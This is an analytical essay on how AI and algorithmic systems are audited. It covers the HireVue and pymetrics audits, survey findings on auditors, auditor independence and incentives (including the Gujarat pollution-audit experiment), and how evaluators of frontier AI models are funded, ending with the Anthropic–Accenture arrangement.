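In the same press release, HireVue said that it had removed visual analysis from new assessments early in 2020. VentureBeat's *What algorithm auditing startups need to succeed* noted that HireVue had decided to phase out facial analysis before ORCAA started, so the audit did not prompt the decision. HireVue said that advances in language analysis had made the visual data unnecessary. EPIC's complaint and the bad press probably contributed too, and HireVue acknowledged the public outcry.

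HireVue replied that anyone could obtain the report, that its press release named the specific case, and that this case overlapped substantially with the assessments most of its candidates took. The press release did mention early-career candidates. But the word "representative" is hard to reconcile with ORCAA's warning, and the critics were right to call the announcement misleading. O'Neil, who was best placed to correct it, told The Markup that she could not comment.

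This is a good example of audit-washing because the company's summary gave a false impression of a fairly candid audit. ORCAA had stated the audit's limits on the first page. The download agreement made the summary harder to challenge. Liz O'Sullivan, co-founder of the monitoring company Arthur, complained that turning "very thoughtful analysis" into marketing undermined the whole field.

In Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination*, Engler compares the two audits and argues that choices about access and publication decide whether an audit is private reflection, public accountability or "theater for public relations". He suggests that under a proper standard, HireVue's audit might count only as a case study or review. But he grants that it gave the public slightly more information than a private review would have, and may have led to improvements. Amazon, by contrast,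 found that its own CV-screening tool was biased against women and eventually shut it down without telling the public, who learned of it from a Reuters reporter years later. If critics attack every weak audit that a company publishes, other companies may prefer Amazon's approach. Critics can best avoid this by focusing on the exaggerated claim, as most of HireVue's critics did.

The pymetrics contract offered some protection against exaggeration. The company could use the university's name in a press release, but it had to describe the relationship accurately and could not edit the report. The auditors also kept the right to speak publicly, so they could have contradicted the company. That right probably matters most, since a company that can't edit a report can still summarize it misleadingly.

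### What cooperation makes possible

Auditing pymetrics from outside would have been very hard. Sending in applications from "Emily" and "Lakisha" would have revealed nothing, because the programs used only data on how people played the games, not their names, sex or race. Outside auditors would have needed to recruit many real players from each group, then find out which ones pymetrics recommended to the employer. However many they recruited, they would not have learned that an employee could skip the fairness check.

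An invited auditor can also start before a system launches, so the company can fix problems before they cause harm. A company that found one audit tolerable may agree to another. HireVue commissioned further audits, starting in January 2023, which covered combinations of race and gender. Wilson and colleagues hoped that their audit would encourage others to try the approach.

The first objection is that a company can negotiate to have the hard questions excluded, as pymetrics did. Wilson and colleagues reply that an audit needs a clear standard, and that pymetrics had already adopted one that regulators had proposed. They published the exclusions and kept their tests secret, so the company could limit what the audit covered but could not prepare for the tests. This defends the audit well as a check on one promise, but it doesn't help an applicant who complains that the games are meaningless.

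Auditors may also soften their findings because they hope to be invited back. Because its payments were fixed, pymetrics could not withhold money over a bad result, but it could still have declined to hire the team again. University researchers can bear that risk more easily than a consultancy that depends on audits for its income. Engler noticed that academics did the more thorough of the two audits, though two cases are far too few to show that this was the reason.

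Dependence also affects which companies get audited. O'Neil told The Markup that lawyers often turned ORCAA down because an audit might uncover a problem their company couldn't fix, and the company would then lose "plausible deniability". Companies that expect to pass are more likely to invite an auditor, so good results from invited audits are weak evidence about the rest of the industry.

Secrecy is the objection with the clearest remedy. The Markup reported that non-disclosure agreements covered almost all audit reports at the time, so auditors couldn't learn from each other's work. The pymetrics contract protected the company's code but still let auditors publish negative findings after 30 days. But a company has to agree to such terms, and those with the most to hide are the least likely to do so. Rumman Chowdhury, who founded the auditing company Parity, had declined jobs where the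 client insisted on reviewing the audit before its release.

### What uninvited auditors can do

An adversarial auditor can investigate those companies without their agreement on what to ask, and they can't withhold the findings. Such an auditor could have asked whether pymetrics's games work, or tested the HireVue products that ORCAA left out.

Critics often point out that outsiders can't see the causes of what they measure, and for a product like pymetrics's, outsiders may have almost nothing to measure. In other cases they don't need to know the cause. Gender Shades showed that face programs performed poorly on darker-skinned women without identifying the cause. Finding it was the companies' job, because they had the code and the training data.

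Outsiders also make mistakes, and publishing one can damage a company unfairly. Auditors can reduce this risk by dating their results and giving the company advance notice, as in the face audits. Insiders' mistakes may go uncorrected for longer when the report is confidential, because few people can check it.

A more serious worry is that hostile audits make companies more secretive. Deborah Raji told Stanford HAI that many companies had become adept at dodging outsiders. If every outside test ends in a bad headline, a cautious company will restrict access for everyone, including auditors who would have worked with it. But HireVue's chief executive told HR Brew that the company sought outside evaluations in part to ease people's concerns, which researchers and campaigners had done much to raise. Some companies probably become more secretive after public criticism, while others look for a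 respectable auditor. These cases can't establish which response is more common, but they suggest that cooperative auditors get some of their work because of adversarial ones.

### Mixed forms

Wilson's team has done audits both with and without the company's cooperation, and had tested Google, Uber and Amazon before it worked for pymetrics. A single audit can also combine the two approaches, as when the team used pymetrics' own code to try to deceive its system. Engler would go further. He wants auditors to have direct access to data, code or models, but thinks they should generally not assume good faith and should check the material for manipulation.

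Other proposals involve the state. Raji's plan, described by Stanford HAI, includes a national system for reporting incidents, which would help decide whom to audit first. Farley and Lansang (2025), in *AI Auditing*, draw on financial auditing and argue for government-mandated audits by professional auditors. Under a mandate, the auditor could have an insider's access without needing the company's goodwill. But someone in government would have to choose the question for the audits, and a badly chosen one would apply to every company.

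### Paying auditors for what they catch

In *Both eyes open*, a paper in the *Journal of Physics: Complexity*, Bova (2024) uses a mathematical model to argue that it would backfire if a government tried to make auditors tougher by paying them a bounty for each unsafe company they catch. Bova calls such bounties "adversarial incentives", but they have little to do with adversarial audits, since the audits in the model are compulsory and the government licenses the auditors.

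The model has 50 auditors and 50 AI companies. Each auditor chooses to be careful or cheap. A careful auditor has a 60 per cent chance of catching an unsafe company but loses one unit of money without government support. A cheap auditor breaks even and catches no unsafe companies. The companies see which kind of auditor they face, and can always be safe, always be unsafe, or be safe only under a careful auditor.

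Companies are tempted to skip safety work because they compete in pairs to bring out a new AI capability first. In Bova's main example, the prize is worth 100 units, averaged over the length of a safe race. Two safe companies each win half the time, so each averages 50 units minus 1 for the cost of safety, or 49. A company that skips safety work moves 1.5 times as fast and beats a safe rival, but has a 60 per cent chance of a disaster that wipes out its winnings. It averages 0.4 × 1.5 × 100 = 60 units, more than the 49 it would get by being safe. If both companies skip safety work, each averages 30.

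With a careful auditor, the unsafe company now escapes detection 40 per cent of the time, which adds 0.4 × 60 = 24 units to its expected payoff. The other 60 per cent of the time, the auditor forces it down to half the safe speed. That leaves it a one-in-three chance of the prize, which adds 0.6 × 33.3 = 20 units. The total of 44 is less than the 49 it could get by being safe, so the company chooses to be safe.

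But this success financially ruins auditors who depend on bounties. The table shows auditors' average profit under a bounty of 1.2 units and under what Bova calls a "vigilant incentive", a fee of 1.2 units that every auditor receives but must return if the government discovers that they missed an unsafe company.

| How companies behave | Bounty, careful auditor | Bounty, cheap auditor | Returnable fee, careful auditor | Returnable fee, cheap auditor |
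|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only under a careful auditor | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |

In the middle row, companies behave safely in front of a careful auditor, who therefore catches nobody and loses money. Auditors copy their more successful peers, so they switch to cheaper, less careful audits, and the companies become unsafe again. A larger bounty doesn't help, because auditors receive it only when they catch an unsafe company. With the returnable fee, the careful auditor earns 0.2 units for deterring the company, while the cheap one has to give the money back.

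The returnable fee is imperfect too. The bottom row shows that once every company is safe, auditors who skip the careful work earn the most, so some auditors become less careful and unsafe conduct returns for a while. The fee also has to exceed the extra cost of careful work, which is one unit here. If the fee is much higher than that, auditors keep slowing companies down even where the risk is low and society would gain from faster progress.

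The model depends heavily on the assumption that companies can see how good their auditor is before they decide how to behave. This is plausible for a licensed firm with a known reputation, but much less plausible for a surprise test by a university. A company that can't tell who is watching may have to behave more carefully all the time, so the model is a poor argument against uninvited audits. It may still apply where auditors build their reputations by exposing scandals, since Bova warns that rating auditors by what they catch could work like a bounty. Ordinary bug bounties are different, because companies offer them voluntarily and face no punishment for what researchers find.

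The returnable fee also depends on the government learning from another source what an auditor missed. Uninvited auditors could provide some of that evidence. Without it, a cheap auditor keeps the fee even after missing a problem. Similarly, according to Engler, an auditor of hiring software in 2021 faced no liability if a court later found that the software discriminated.

The model also leaves out bribery and collusion, and Bova did not test it against data from any real market. Cutting the number of auditors from 50 to 10 does not change the results, and paying even a fifth of the money as bounties undoes the benefit of the returnable fee. But with 10 AI companies instead of 50, the companies behave more erratically and fewer auditors are careful where the danger is greatest. Bova concedes that auditing may then be too weak to protect society from the largest companies' systems, and only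 a handful of companies build the most capable models.

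## 2022: what auditors said when they were surveyed

Nobody knew how typical the pymetrics and HireVue audits were. Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini (2022) set out to describe the whole field in *Who Audits the Auditors?*. They catalogued 438 people at 189 organisations who audited AI or did closely related work, including in-house audit teams, consultants, academics, campaigners and regulators. They chose leaders from this list for ten interviews of 45 to 60 minutes each, then used the interviews to write a survey. The interviewees included pymetrics's chief executive, Frida Polli, and ORCAA's Cathy O'Neil, but only one third-party auditor, an anonymous journalist.

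The team sent the survey to people on the list, then opened it to anyone who saw it on social media or in the newsletter of the Algorithmic Justice League, the campaign group that Buolamwini founded. Between 23 September and 29 October 2021, 152 people answered. Only 57 came from the invited list, about 13 per cent of the catalogue. Of the 152, 56 had ever worked on an AI audit, including 12 first-party, 16 second-party and 11 third-party auditors.

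The survey missed many auditors. The outreach was in English, 90 respondents lived in the US, and Africa, Asia and South America had one auditor each. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) reports that a later study, *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025), also found people from the Global South consistently under-represented among evaluators. The survey team did not systematically look for community groups that run their own audits. The survey also closed a year before ChatGPT's release, so the answers mostly concern systems like hiring tools, credit scoring and social media.

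In 2021 there was no register of AI auditors from which to draw a random sample. Even a random sample of 152 people would have a margin of error of about 8 percentage points, and one of 56 people about 13. This sample is also likely to be biased, because people who answer a survey in a campaign group's newsletter probably favour audits already. The survey is therefore weak evidence of how many people in the field support audits, but better evidence of where supporters disagree. The interviews can show that a problem exists and how it comes about, but not how common it is.

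### Agreement that the law should require audits

The table gives the answers of all 152 respondents, in per cent.

| Question | Majority view | Where they split |
|---|---|---|
| Should the law require AI audits? | Yes, 95 | For high-stakes systems only, 53; for all systems, 42 |
| Should it require disclosure of the results? | Yes, 82 | Full code, methods and results, 42; key figures only, 39 |
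| Should it define what an audit is? | Narrowly no, it should only set standards, 53 | Yes, 47 |
| Should one body regulate audits? | No, a separate regulator for each industry, 73 | |
| Who is responsible for bias in a bought-in tool? | Both seller and buyer, 86 | |

Costanza-Chock and colleagues sometimes attribute the first two majorities to auditors, but the figures include 96 people who had never done an audit. Even if all 96 wanted mandatory audits, at least 48 of the 56 auditors (86 per cent) must have wanted them too, so the auditors surveyed largely agreed on this. The same calculation shows only that at least half the auditors supported disclosure.

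Two heads of auditing consultancies disagreed about defining audits in law, so the split over definitions is not between insiders and outsiders. Liz O'Sullivan, by then chief executive of Parity, worried that if a law required "audits" without defining them, disingenuous firms would rush to sell them. O'Neil feared that a legal definition would be too narrow. New York City's hiring law, which sets a bias metric, later gave both sides a test case.

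Respondents also ranked 13 possible policies. Mandatory audits came first, and formal accreditation of auditors was near the bottom, with 75 people placing it last. Costanza-Chock and colleagues still recommended considering accreditation because many auditors doubted that their peers were rigorous, but warned that it could shut out journalists and community groups.

The doubts arose partly because auditors had no common method. Only 7 per cent used a standardised framework and set of tools, and an in-house audit lead at a social media company told the team that there were "literally no standards".

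Schiff, Kelley and Camacho Ibáñez (2024), in *The emergence of artificial intelligence ethics auditing*, reported some progress. They contacted 100 auditors and interviewed 34 of them, from 23 organisations in seven countries, between April and August 2022. These auditors mentioned dozens of laws, standards and frameworks, and were starting to converge on the EU's AI Act, then a draft, and NIST's risk management framework. But the interviews began only six months after the survey closed, and all the interviewees worked in the private sector, so some of the apparent progress may come from asking different people. Knowing of a standard is also easier than applying one. An in-house auditor in Canada had planned to define fairness and then measure it, but gave up after reading more about the subject.

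Participants in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) made the same complaint, describing existing standards as inconsistent and largely private, although they were commenting on a new framework to the researchers who had designed it. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* found that over half the documents in the literature on system integration audits did not specify who the auditor would be.

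### The split over disclosure

On disclosure, about 64 people favored releasing everything and 59 favored releasing only key figures. In practice, few auditors released either. Of the 43 auditors asked for a link to their audit process, seven linked to any documentation and four to results. Several said that client confidentiality prevented them.

O'Neil explained why an auditor can't solve this alone: if she demanded disclosure, clients "simply won't hire me" and could go to an auditor who didn't demand it. Costanza-Chock and colleagues reply that clients would lose this option if the law required every auditor to disclose. This is a strong argument for some mandatory disclosure, but it doesn't settle how much, because attackers or the audited company's competitors might exploit a complete report. Costanza-Chock and colleagues mention two precedents: restaurant inspections, which anyone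 can read, and airline safety audits, which only vetted parties can request.

The journalist they interviewed had a practical reason to share as much as possible. The journalist's team gives its methods, data and code to the company under investigation, because nobody has a stronger motive to find mistakes. Correcting the errors the company finds makes the final report more reliable.

Costanza-Chock and colleagues also argue that publication doesn't reduce trust in auditors. When respondents named the best auditors, everyone who received more than one mention had published an audit. O'Neil had nine mentions, and Buolamwini, Gebru and Raji had six. But people can hardly praise audits they have never seen. Two of the people named also ran the survey, and one of the two had founded the group whose newsletter advertised it, so the result deserves little weight.

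The consultants and in-house auditors whom Schiff and colleagues interviewed wrote reports almost entirely for their clients' internal use. Publication was mostly hypothetical, and the decision to publish was not theirs. One interviewee suggested that a company could edit the internal report into a public version, as a "sweetener for regulators".

Evaluators of the most capable models often publish reports, but these leave out other information readers need. For *Audit Cards* (2025), Staufer, Yang and colleagues interviewed 10 experts and examined 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to early 2025. They scored each report from 0 to 2 on how fully it covered various topics. The average was 1.25 for what was evaluated, 0.35 for the evaluators' access and resources, and 0.15 for how the evaluators were chosen and paid. Only three reports scored above zero on the last topic, all from AI developers.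 The seven reports from METR, Apollo Research and UK AISI scored zero on it.

Staufer and colleagues scored only what the reports disclosed, so a zero doesn't mean that an evaluator was biased. Readers can guess who funds a state body like UK AISI. The omission matters more for the other evaluators, and it would be easy to fix, because they can disclose their funding without revealing trade secrets. AEF-1, a standard for AI evaluations cited by Brundage and colleagues, requires evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest, including financial dependence.

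The newer models also gave auditors a better reason for some secrecy. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Under the radar?* (2024) draws on conversations with 16 experts from AI developers, evaluation companies, universities and civil society between January and April 2024. It warns that a developer may train a model on the questions evaluators will use to test it. The institute therefore suggests that regulators could keep some tests confidential. This risk weakens the case for releasing everything but doesn't justify hiding the results.

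Different people answered different questions in these studies, so the results can't show whether the even split of 2021 has narrowed. But the subject of the dispute did change, from whether a consultant's client would allow any publication to what a published report should contain. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) notes that by November 2026 the dispute also covered what evaluators working inside AI companies could publish.

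### What keeps auditors out

Auditors in the 2021 survey ranked companies' unwillingness to be audited as their biggest obstacle, followed by cost. The in-house lead at the social media company had encountered the same fear of finding a problem that O'Neil described to The Markup. No first-party auditor lacked necessary data or technical access, but 58 per cent of second-party and 50 per cent of third-party auditors did. These groups were so small that one person could shift a figure by several points, though one would expect outsiders to have less access than insiders.

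More auditors lacked reports of harm after a system's launch (42 per cent) than lacked technical inputs to the system (35 per cent). An auditor who can read a system's code may still not know whom the system has hurt, though debates about access often focus on code.

Respondents also disagreed about how much the code matters. Overall, 74 per cent rejected the view that a bias audit should focus on unequal outcomes and can ignore the code and methods behind them. Only 33 per cent of first-party auditors and 38 per cent of third-party auditors rejected it. Each of these figures represents a handful of people, but they are a reason not to assume that every auditor wants to see the code.

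*Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (Ojewale, Steed and colleagues, 2024) draws on 27 interviews with 35 people who audit AI or build auditing tools, at 24 organisations in North America and Europe. The researchers recruited through their own professional contacts and referrals, and Raji was a co-author, so the study is not fully independent of the 2021 survey. But it included journalists, campaigners and government staff, whom Schiff and colleagues left out.

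One journalist said that inside access "can actually be a trap", because the view from inside is limited and the outputs are what affect people's lives. An auditor from a civil society group wanted the power to force companies to hand over data, and complained that companies usually admit only people willing to praise the technology. Both distrusted access that a company controls, but the journalist favored working from outside, while the auditor wanted access that companies couldn't refuse. The journalist's approach suits products whose outputs outsiders can collect, but the auditor has the better case for a product like pymetrics's, which gives outsiders little to collect.

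Legal fears persisted too. In 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of researchers studying its advertising with data donated by users. The company first suggested that a privacy settlement with the Federal Trade Commission required this, but dropped that claim when the commission contradicted it. The journalist would have preferred an exemption from US anti-hacking law to the data access the EU was promising researchers, because platforms that had to provide access had "somehow always made it impossible to do real accountability".

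Companies sometimes keep auditors out without meaning to. Schiff and colleagues heard repeatedly that clients did not know where their data was, which models used it or who had made the design decisions. One auditor in the UK said that clients were "nowhere near ready" for an audit. A legal right of access would not help much in such cases, because the company never kept the records.

Experts consulted by the Ada Lovelace Institute in 2024 also said the obstacle was developers' discretion over access. Evaluators without an existing relationship with a company had limited access.

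### The people affected

In the 2021 ranking of policies, a duty to tell people when an automated system makes decisions about them came second, and a system for reporting harm came third. Respondents agreed less about involving those people in audits. Of 46 auditors, 19 (41 per cent) called it critical to involve those most at risk of harm, and only two linked to a method that showed evidence of doing so. Confidentiality may partly explain why so few did. An in-house auditor gave another reason: workshops with affected people had produced "lots of sticky notes" and a few product tweaks, but had never changed a model or its data.

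The private-sector auditors in Schiff and colleagues' study spent most of their time with technical and governance staff, and only a few approached members of the public. Auditors interviewed by Ojewale and colleagues wanted affected people to participate more because they can point out harms that an auditor would miss. The auditors also warned against consulting people for show and said participants should receive fair pay.

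### What clients do with the findings

In 2021, 80 per cent of auditors had recommended changes that a client did not make. This figure doesn't show how often clients act, because an auditor whose clients made nine changes out of ten would still count towards it. The survey's questions about auditors' powers are more informative. Of 43 auditors, 28 (65 per cent) lacked a commitment from the company to fix problems within a set time, and 23 (53 per cent) could not require changes before a system's launch. Among all respondents, 89 per cent agreed that companies act on ethical problems only under public pressure.

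Later interviews suggest that many auditors don't track the outcome either. When Schiff and colleagues asked auditors how they measured success, many had no specific measure, and some had never considered the question. Some counted finishing the report as success, while others looked for changes in how the client worked.

For the most capable models, the decision is often whether to release the model at all. The experts the Ada Lovelace Institute consulted said evaluations may not always change that decision, and the institute concluded that regulators need the power to block a release. An auditor interviewed by Ojewale and colleagues argued that designing the penalties should matter as much as designing the audit.

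## 2022 onward: who chooses and pays the auditor

Clients can avoid an auditor who insists on disclosure, as O'Neil warned, and they can also avoid one who is too strict. Suppose the hiring firm from the first section gets two offers. One auditor wants to draw its own random sample of job applications, and the other will accept whatever sample the firm supplies. If the firm picks the easier auditor, and other firms do the same, careful auditors lose work to careless ones, even if nobody bribes anyone or lies.

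Charging a fixed fee, like the one pymetrics paid, or working for free doesn't remove this pressure. Brundage and colleagues note that evaluators of frontier models also depend on companies for access to the next model.

Raji and colleagues argued in 2022 that AI policy was ignoring what other industries had learned about auditor independence. They compared US audit systems in areas including children's toys, organic food and nursing homes, and reviewed research on what makes audits reliable. They warned that if a company chooses and pays its auditor, sets the scope and access, and faces few consequences afterwards, a third-party audit may be "functionally indistinguishable" from one the company does itself.

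### Lessons from other industries

Studies of car inspections found that drivers who could choose their inspector tended to choose a lenient one and were less likely to return to an emissions testing station that had given their car a bad result. Raji and colleagues cite similar findings for credit ratings, factory inspections and company accounts.

The danger grows when the auditor can also sell the client other services. The energy company Enron paid the accounting firm Arthur Andersen for both auditing and consulting. Many observers think Andersen's fear of losing such a lucrative client contributed to accounts that overstated Enron's profits by $1.5 billion. In 2002 Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to supervise the auditors of public companies. Later research found lower-quality audits even when a client had only shown interest in buying other services.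 However, one study found no such effect on the expert reports that auditors write for companies facing a takeover.

Auditors were also more lenient with suppliers they had inspected before, according to an analysis of nearly 17,000 supplier audits. Replacing auditors every few years could reduce this leniency, but the evidence for doing so is mixed, because each new auditor has to rebuild the knowledge the previous one had. Raji and colleagues give the example of housing advertisements on a large platform, where an auditor might need a long time just to understand the data.

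They recommended that a regulator or accreditation body choose the auditor, or that a central fund pay for the audit. An oversight board like the PCAOB could decide whether auditors must rotate, discipline those who break professional standards, and forbid them from selling other services to the companies they audit. The best evidence for these remedies comes from an experiment with factories in India.

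### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required certain highly polluting plants to hire a private auditor, who visits three times a year, measures the plant's pollution and reports to the state's pollution regulator. According to J-PAL, a research centre that runs experiments on public policy, auditors needed accreditation, could not do consultancy for plants they audited, and could lose their certification for inaccurate work. An audit firm also had to leave a plant after three years. Despite these safeguards, the plants still chose and paid their auditors.

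Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, but a proper one at a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system. The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. About half, chosen at random, came under new rules for two years:

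1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and usually leave a small profit.
3. Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random fifth of the auditors' measurements, typically about ten days later and without warning.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched these re-checks. The more accurate half of the auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

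The other plants continued to hire their own auditors. Near the end of the second year, the colleges re-checked a sample of these plants too. The colleges found 56% of readings within the legal limit, whereas the auditors had reported about 85%.

The auditors had favoured figures just below the limit, which attract less attention than very clean results. The table shows the percentage of readings for suspended particles in plants' boiler smoke that fell between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself.

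| Who chose the auditor | Auditors' readings | Re-checks |
|---|---|---|
| The plant | 73 | 19 |
| The researchers, at random | 39 | 14 |

Across all pollutants, the new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent, though the table shows that some auditors still made them.

Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and they reported more violations at the plants with the new rules. The improvement therefore didn't depend on finding more honest auditors.

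The plants also became cleaner. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Part of this modest effect came from a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the estimate fell to between 0.11 and 0.14. The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. Water pollution improved most clearly, and most of the improvement seems to have come from the dirtiest plants. They had the most to fear because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for them. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off water or electricity to about one plant in ten.

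Raji and colleagues cite the experiment as evidence that auditors are more accurate when a common pool pays them. This slightly oversimplifies the result, because the pool was one of four changes whose effects Duflo and colleagues could not separate. They thought the changes worked only in combination. A plant could secretly pay its assigned auditor for a good report if nobody re-checked the work, and even with re-checks, a reputation for leniency would still win business unless auditors were assigned at random. Reported pollution jumped when auditors began to be paid for accuracy, which suggests that accuracy pay helped. This evidence is weaker than the main result because every auditor under the new rules started accuracy pay at the same time.

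Re-checks like these could also supply the evidence that Bova's returnable fee depends on.

### From factories to AI companies

Pollution is easier to re-check than AI safety because it has units and a legal limit, and a second team can measure it with the same equipment. According to Brundage and colleagues, evaluators of frontier models use different tests and scoring rules, and small differences in set-up can substantially change the results. If one team finds that a model can't carry out a certain cyberattack and a second team gets it to succeed, the first team may have been careless, the second may have been better at prompting, or the company may have changed the model in between. Until evaluators agree on methods, paying them according to how well their results match would often be unfair. A fund could more fairly pay for repeating a fixed set of tests on a fixed version of a model,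 but this would check only part of an evaluator's work.

Random assignment also requires auditors who can replace one another. In the first year of the experiment, 42 audit firms were working in the sample, and more auditors wanted to join the new scheme than it could use. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues estimated that only a few hundred people worked full time on safety evaluations of frontier AI. METR had roughly 21 to 50 staff and Apollo Research 15 to 20. AI auditors also specialise, so a random draw might give a team a job it can't do. Apollo mostly tests for deception, for example, while the non-profit SecureBio assesses biological risks. Drawing lots within each speciality would avoid that problem, but it would change little with only one or two candidates to draw from.

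An article in Fortune (2026) argues that evaluators, cybersecurity companies and major audit firms already have much of the expertise, but lack a system that requires and rewards independent evaluation. This is compatible with the small headcount. Brundage and colleagues think evaluators could probably cover frontier developers broadly at lower levels of assurance, but could not immediately provide the most demanding audits to every developer.

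Legal enforcement is a bigger obstacle. Gujarat could close a plant that failed to submit an audit, so a plant could not simply refuse the auditor it was given. An AI company that admits evaluators voluntarily can turn away any it dislikes. Honest findings also led to cleaner factories partly because the regulator punished the worst polluters, and a central fund can't punish companies by itself.

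The experiment is most useful to AI policy as a warning about partial reforms. Accreditation, limits on consultancy and compulsory rotation all appear in proposals for auditing AI. Gujarat had all three, and its auditors still reported many polluting plants as clean.

### Who else could pay?

Brundage and colleagues say that philanthropists and AI companies provide most of the money for frontier AI assessment. They list several alternatives but recommend none, because evidence on them is limited. They want progress towards a better funding model by the end of 2026.

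Under an **industry levy**, every frontier developer would pay into a fund that an industry body or independent organisation would use to pay auditors. No auditor would depend on a fee from the company it was reviewing, and even a small levy might support a much larger auditing field. The main objection is that whoever runs the fund could favour friendly auditors, and with so few developers paying, each would have considerable influence.

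Tech Policy Press's *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* suggests having an independent manager run the pooled fund, as was done with the AI Safety Fund, an earlier research fund. This might also ease antitrust concerns about competitors pooling their money. The plan would require assessors to have a track record in red-teaming and good internal security. Industry, academics and non-profits would help write these requirements, so companies could still influence who is allowed to assess them.

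An insurer that underestimates a risk loses money, so it should want an accurate audit more than a flattering one. Brundage and colleagues consider this a promising incentive. But insurers need trustworthy audits before they can price the risk. As Fortune points out, they have no trusted outside basis for judging catastrophic AI risks, which makes it hard for them to fund the first audits. Some insurers have asked governments about excluding AI risks from their policies, and an insurer that doesn't cover a risk has little reason to pay anyone to measure it. Policies also have limits, so an insurer that can lose at most $1 billion gains little from learning whether an accident would cost $10 billion or $100 billion.

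Hospitals, banks and other businesses that use AI for high-stakes work could pay for audits of the models they buy. They have good reason to care whether the models are reliable. But each would also benefit from an audit that another customer paid for, and they have less reason to fund tests for harms to people outside their business.

**Philanthropy.** Donations allow an evaluator to refuse the auditee's money altogether, but make it depend on donors, and AI safety has few large ones. The newsletter article *Who Funds the Watchdogs* raises a concern about Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Coefficient Giving, the field's dominant funder. Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and joined Anthropic's technical staff in January 2025. The article reports no evidence that this role directly influenced grants, but objects that no mechanism rules out such influence. This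 is a good reason to seek a wider range of donors, though it doesn't show that any evaluator with a grant is biased.

A government could pay auditors from taxes or collect fees from companies and distribute them. Unlike a charity, it could also require companies to accept the auditor. In *Fund and facilitate growth of the accountability ecosystem*, NTIA favours more federal support for independent auditing, possibly including data and computing, and wants the government to develop the ability to run evaluations itself.

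The main objection is that auditors would depend on politicians. Brundage and colleagues report that UK AISI had more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, while its US counterpart had far less. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that in September 2026 the White House wanted the industry to find ways to police itself. Governments may also be reluctant to publicise faults in companies that they hope will beat foreign rivals.

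A compulsory levy, with an independent body assigning the auditors, would come closest to the system that worked in Gujarat. It would need a law and a way to re-check the auditors' work. A voluntary fund could start sooner, but companies could stop paying when they disliked the results.

### Evaluators that refuse fees

METR relies on donations and names foundations, pooled funds, individuals and UK AISI among its supporters. In August 2026 it reported raising about $71 million in commitments in six months. It says it takes no funding from frontier AI companies, though companies have given it free access to models and computing credits for its tests.

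Running a frontier model through many long tasks is expensive, so the credits are valuable. They make METR less dependent on the company than a fee would, because METR can't use them to pay salaries. But a company could reduce them after an unwelcome report, or offer enough for a quick test and too little for a thorough one. An evaluator could lower these risks by agreeing on the amount before testing begins and disclosing it with the results. Donors could also pay for the computing.

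### FrontierMath

In November 2024 Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute, introduced FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems for testing AI. OpenAI had funded the work, but Epoch AI did not disclose this until 20 December. On the same day, OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved about a quarter of the problems, far more than earlier models.

Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know about OpenAI's involvement. OpenAI had access to most of the problems and solutions, although it had agreed verbally not to train on them. In January 2025 Epoch AI explained that its contract had prevented it from disclosing OpenAI's involvement earlier, and accepted that it should have pushed harder for the right to tell contributors.

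Nobody has shown that OpenAI trained o3 on the problems, but readers of the score needed to know that OpenAI had paid for the test and could see most of the answers. Earlier disclosure would have let mathematicians decide whether to take part and let readers treat the score with more caution. OpenAI would still have had access, so Epoch AI also needed problems that OpenAI had never seen, and it was preparing a separate set of these.

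### Anthropic and Accenture

The largest test of having the audited company pay its auditor began in September 2026. Anthropic announced in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that the consulting firm Accenture would place evaluators inside Anthropic. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, would lead the work, which includes red-teaming models and testing their safeguards. Anthropic and Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for such evaluation.

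The billion dollars is a forecast of investment by each company, not Accenture's fee. But Anthropic does pay Accenture directly for the evaluations. In the same announcement, Anthropic said that pooled or government funding would be better, but that neither existed yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). This is a reasonable defence of a temporary arrangement, but it would be more convincing if Anthropic set a date for ending direct payment or committed to putting the same money into a pool once one exists.

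Accenture's other business with Anthropic may matter more than the fee. In December 2025 Anthropic announced a partnership under which about 30,000 Accenture staff would receive training on its Claude models and the two companies would jointly fund a centre for designing new AI products. PYMNTS's *Anthropic and Accenture Team to Help Businesses Deploy AI* cites a Wall Street Journal report that the deal made Accenture one of Anthropic's three largest business customers. Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, according to Stanciuc.

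Accenture makes money by helping other businesses use Anthropic's Claude models, which its evaluators are supposed to criticise. A serious finding against Claude could therefore hurt Accenture's sales. A ban on auditors selling consultancy to the companies they audit might miss this conflict, because Accenture buys Anthropic's product and sells related services to other companies. Rules for AI auditors would also need to cover auditors that are customers or resellers of the company they audit.

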